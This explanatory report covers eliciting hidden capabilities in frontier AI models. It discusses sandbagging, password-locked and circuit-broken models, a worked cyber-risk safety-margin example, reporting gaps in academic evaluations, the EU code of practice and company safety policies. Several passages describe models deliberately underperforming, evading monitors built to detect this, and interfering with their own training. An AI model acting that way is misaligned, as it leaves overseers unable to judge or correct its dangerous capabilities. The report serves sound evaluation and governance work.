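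Training may fail to remove the behavior it penalizes, but there is good reason to expect that it usually succeeds. A model that sandbags has to follow some line of reasoning such as "this is a test, so I should do badly". Dropping that reasoning is a simple change that should need few examples, just as removing refusals takes very few.

But a model that rarely underperforms gives training little to work with. If it holds back on ten of 10,000 training tasks, and each adds one unit to the loss, the average loss rises by only 0.001. Those ten tasks could still be the ones that matter. Training may also be unable to elicit some skills at all. Clymer imagines a model that keeps learning while it works by updating an internal state. It might be able to learn effectively for a month only because it had learned effectively for days at a time in training. If the model hid this skill, developers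 would have no way to elicit it, because training directly on month-long tasks tends not to converge.

A model could also deliberately interfere with training. It might avoid trying good strategies during reinforcement learning. People could counter this by telling it which strategy to try and checking that it did. More speculatively, it might arrange its own computation so that any small change to its goals made it fail badly, which would steer training away from such changes. Clymer doubts whether this would work and worries more about ordinary failures, such as too few demonstrations.

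The clearest failure to elicit a hidden capability so far involved a password-locked model that had undergone circuit-breaking. Fine-tuning recovered little of its hidden performance, even though the demonstrations rewarded correct answers. The researchers had created this obstacle themselves, and nobody knows how often something similar arises in normal training.

### A cheaper argument, without fine-tuning

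Some developers only prompt a helpful-only model, and Clymer describes how they might justify this. Training a model to be helpful should remove any underperformance that shows up across many tasks, including a general reluctance to do harmful things, as long as the training includes some dangerous requests. The training would probably not remove sandbagging confined to a few important tasks, so the developer has to argue separately that such sandbagging is unlikely.

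When Clymer wrote, he thought models were not yet capable of deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. That argument is much weaker now that GPT-6 Astra can underperform when instructed to without triggering monitors built to detect this. The pattern of scores could also provide evidence. A model that sandbags on a few tasks will score unexpectedly low on them. If it sandbags on many, training is more likely to remove the behavior, because developers constantly try to improve a model's general abilities. But evaluators can recognize an unexpectedly low score only if they know roughly what to expect, and predictions are least accurate for unusual skills with few related benchmarks.

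### Testing the method on a planted skill

A developer can also test its elicitation method on models trained to hide a known skill, such as password-locked models. If the method recovers the skill in several models that hide it in different ways, it may well work on the model being evaluated too.

Clymer also worries that natural sandbagging may work differently from the planted kind. He adds that a sufficiently capable model might underperform in the check too, and that researchers can plant only skills they can already observe, so the check doesn't cover abilities that nobody has managed to bring out. He still thinks a few varied successes would be strong evidence that training easily removes sandbagging however it arose, because there is independent reason to expect this.

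### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help a criminal group of about five people break into business software. It will add safeguards before release if such a group could use the model to solve 40% of a certain kind of task. All the figures in this example are invented.

The company prepares 50 test tasks, each with one flawed program to break into. The model gets a command line and ten attempts at each task, with 20 million tokens per attempt. A task counts as solved if any attempt works. Eight experienced engineers have six weeks to get the best result they can from a version of the model that doesn't refuse the tasks.

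With good prompts and tools, the model solves 2 of the 50 tasks, or 4%. The engineers then fine-tune it on 400 other tasks, first with solutions written by security experts and then with rewards for working attacks, after which it solves 9 of the 50, or 18%. If the nine include the original two, seven tasks went from unsolved to solved and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all seven would go the same way only one time in 64, so the improvement is probably real.

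From the first result alone, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 12%. After fine-tuning, the model scored 18%. The calculation was correct, but a confidence interval like this one accounts only for chance in which 50 tasks the company chose, not for the possibility that a better method would raise the score.

To see how much this method might miss, the company takes a similar model that solves 40 of another 50 tasks and trains it to solve only two unless the prompt contains a password. A second team, which doesn't know the password, repeats the six-week procedure and gets the model to solve 36. The method has recovered 34 of the 38 hidden successes, or 89%.

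The company can now work out a safety margin by adding one allowance at a time.

| Allowance | Upper estimate |
|---|---|
| None: the measured score after fine-tuning | 18% |
| Luck in the choice of 50 tasks, at 95% confidence | 29% |
| The method recovers only 89% of a hidden gain over prompting | 32% |
| Better prompts, tools and training in the next six months, worth six points on the company's past models | 38% |

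The third row comes from dividing the gain over prompting, 29 − 4 = 25 points, by 0.89 and adding the 4 back. With all the allowances, the estimate is 20 points above the measured score and just below the 40% threshold. With a threshold of 30%, the company could not have claimed to be under it, even though the model scored only 18%.

Eight engineers spent six weeks prompting and fine-tuning the model, which then solved 18% of the tasks. The same method recovered 89% of a skill hidden by a password in a similar model. The strongest conclusion these data support is roughly that a group of five with similar tools would probably get the new model to solve fewer than 40% of such tasks during the next six months, if nothing hides its skill more effectively than that password did.

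Most of the risk comes from the condition in the last sentence. Suppose the company also tried a planted model with a lock that was harder to undo, and its method recovered only 50% of the skill. The third row would then be 54%, and the company would need the safeguards. It should therefore test several kinds of lock and use the lowest recovery, unless it has reason to think the worst case could not arise in the real model.

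The model may have learned something from the 400 training tasks, so the data don't show that the original weights already supported an 18% score. This makes no difference for criminals who steal the weights, since they could train the model too, but 18% may overestimate the success rate of criminals who can only use the public chatbot. The average would also be the wrong measure if a single success at one kind of task could be disastrous. Even with no successes in 50 tests, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate would be about 6%.

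Several events should make the company test again before the six months are up:

- It trains the model further, gives it new tools or raises the token limit.
- Someone publishes a method that beats the company's own on a public benchmark or on the planted model.
- A user gets the model to do something that the evaluation suggested it could not do.
- Researchers find a naturally trained model that hides a skill from fine-tuning.

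### Can a developer claim more than a lower bound?

OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because tools and elicitation techniques keep improving. Past testing gives this view a lot of support. For example, models' arithmetic scores before 2022 didn't show how much the prompt "Let's think step by step" would raise them.

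People who trust strong fine-tuning can reply that the 2022 result came from changing the prompt, and that training works even when nobody knows the right wording, as it did on most of the password-locked models. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to find any useful skills their models have, and they spend far more on training than a small group of criminals could. Despite his objections, Clymer thinks companies that want to keep risk low can reasonably simplify for now, as long as they state their assumptions openly.

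The disagreement depends largely on how closely natural underperformance resembles the planted kind. If it is superficial and leaves the skill intact, as seems to be the case in most planted models, competent fine-tuning will usually bring the model close to its best performance. The circuit-broken model shows that underperformance can go deeper. Fine-tuning results are also less convincing for work that no program can check.

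OpenAI is right about what a test measures. But a company that releases a model has already acted as though the model's dangerous capabilities are below some level, whether or not it publishes a figure. An upper estimate with its assumptions written out, as in the worked example, at least lets outsiders see which assumption to challenge. The company should present this forecast separately from the score.

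### What published studies report

Readers can judge a low score only if they know which model the testers used and how they ran it. In an audit first posted in May 2026 and revised that September, Gringras and Salahshoor checked how often academic papers give this information. They searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning.

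Only 18.4% of the papers with analysable full text gave the date of the test. Of those about models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A doctor who read such an abstract might conclude that AI can't diagnose a disease, when the study had shown only that one small model failed with reasoning switched off and no tools.

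The audit also used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far the tested models were behind the best ones available. The index combines many benchmarks into one number, and GPT-5 scores 150 on it. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best public model at the time. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between tested models and the best public ones was growing by about four points a year.

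The size of that gap is uncertain, because most papers gave no test date and the team had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known index value, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also be more careful in other ways. The team used a language model to read the papers and checked its work mainly against other language models, because it could not afford to have people code so many. The search probably found about 60% of the relevant papers from 2023 onwards.

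Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with better models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. To illustrate how small shortfalls could compound, they describe a study that falls 10% short on each of nine settings, such as the model's version, tools and prompt. If the effects multiplied, the study would measure 0.9^9, or about 39%, of what the best setup could achieve. In practice the settings interact, and a strong one can partly make up for a weak one.

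Stricter journals do somewhat better. The audit cites an earlier study of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which 50.9% gave the test date and 49.1% gave the exact prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist of such details and want journals and funders to require it.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union has made elicitation part of its rules for the most capable models. Companies can meet their legal duties under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act by following a code of practice or by showing in some other way that they comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on a website that explains the law. The duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its availability, as Riegler and colleagues describe.

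The code's safety and security chapter, reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, commits companies to "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation. Their methods must minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and the risk that the model deceives testers, for example by sandbagging. Companies must at least match the skill of people who might misuse the model, and test it with tools and agent programs like those it is likely to have in use. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission cites this part of the code as covering models that work autonomously.

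The code also says that evaluation teams should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. It treats 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most serious risks. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Before selling the model in the EU, they must send the AI Office a report that explains how they elicited its capabilities, what would invalidate their conclusions and how large their safety margins were. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

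Companies must update the report when further training, new tools or more computing time changes what the model can do, or when better evaluation methods undermine the old results. For their most capable models they generally have to update it every six months in any case.

The code does not specify a test of whether elicitation worked. It requires evaluations to be valid and gives examples of how to show this, such as repeating them with stronger or weaker prompts and reading the transcripts closely. Those checks can expose a poor method, but a model that sandbagged consistently could pass them. A company could therefore describe a thorough, up-to-date elicitation procedure and comply without ever testing it on a model known to have a hidden skill.

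### What the companies promise and report

Companies' own safety policies vary more. METR found in December 2025 that seven of the 12 published policies covered elicitation: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft's policy, among the most detailed, provided for fine-tuning on the capability being tested, or for prompts and tools chosen to maximise it, with resources extrapolated to those of likely attackers. OpenAI planned to test with its highest settings, the best available agent programs and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and to add fine-tuning if it was going to release the weights. Google DeepMind set no minimum, writing only that it would "seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations".

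Anthropic's policy at the time came closest to demanding an upper bound. To conclude that a model was below a danger threshold, the company had to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the main text of the version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no equivalent standard for elicitation. It commits the company to publishing a report every three to six months on its evaluations, their results and its reasoning about the risks. Outside reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, but the policy guarantees a full outside review only when a report covers models above a high capability threshold and leaves out important information, or when a trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

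The change gives Anthropic more room to choose its methods as models improve, and outsiders may learn more from regular reports than from a fixed rule. But readers now have to judge from each report whether the elicitation was strong enough, which they can do only if the company describes it in detail.

Many companies have said very little about how they elicit their models' capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for their leading models in November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each reported several methods, such as tools, repeated attempts and model versions that don't refuse, although OpenAI's report on GPT-5 did not specify which evaluations had used some of them. The comparison found no mention of elicitation methods from xAI, DeepSeek,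 Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Meta, even though Meta's own policy included a commitment to prepare models with the tools that an attacker might use.

In the policy passages on elicitation that METR quotes, no company commits to testing its method on a model trained to hide a known skill. Researchers have published ways to build such models, and the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives evaluators a more systematic way to compare methods. A company that already fine-tunes its models for dangerous-capability tests could run the same procedure on a model with a hidden skill, then publish the share of the skill it recovered alongside the test score.
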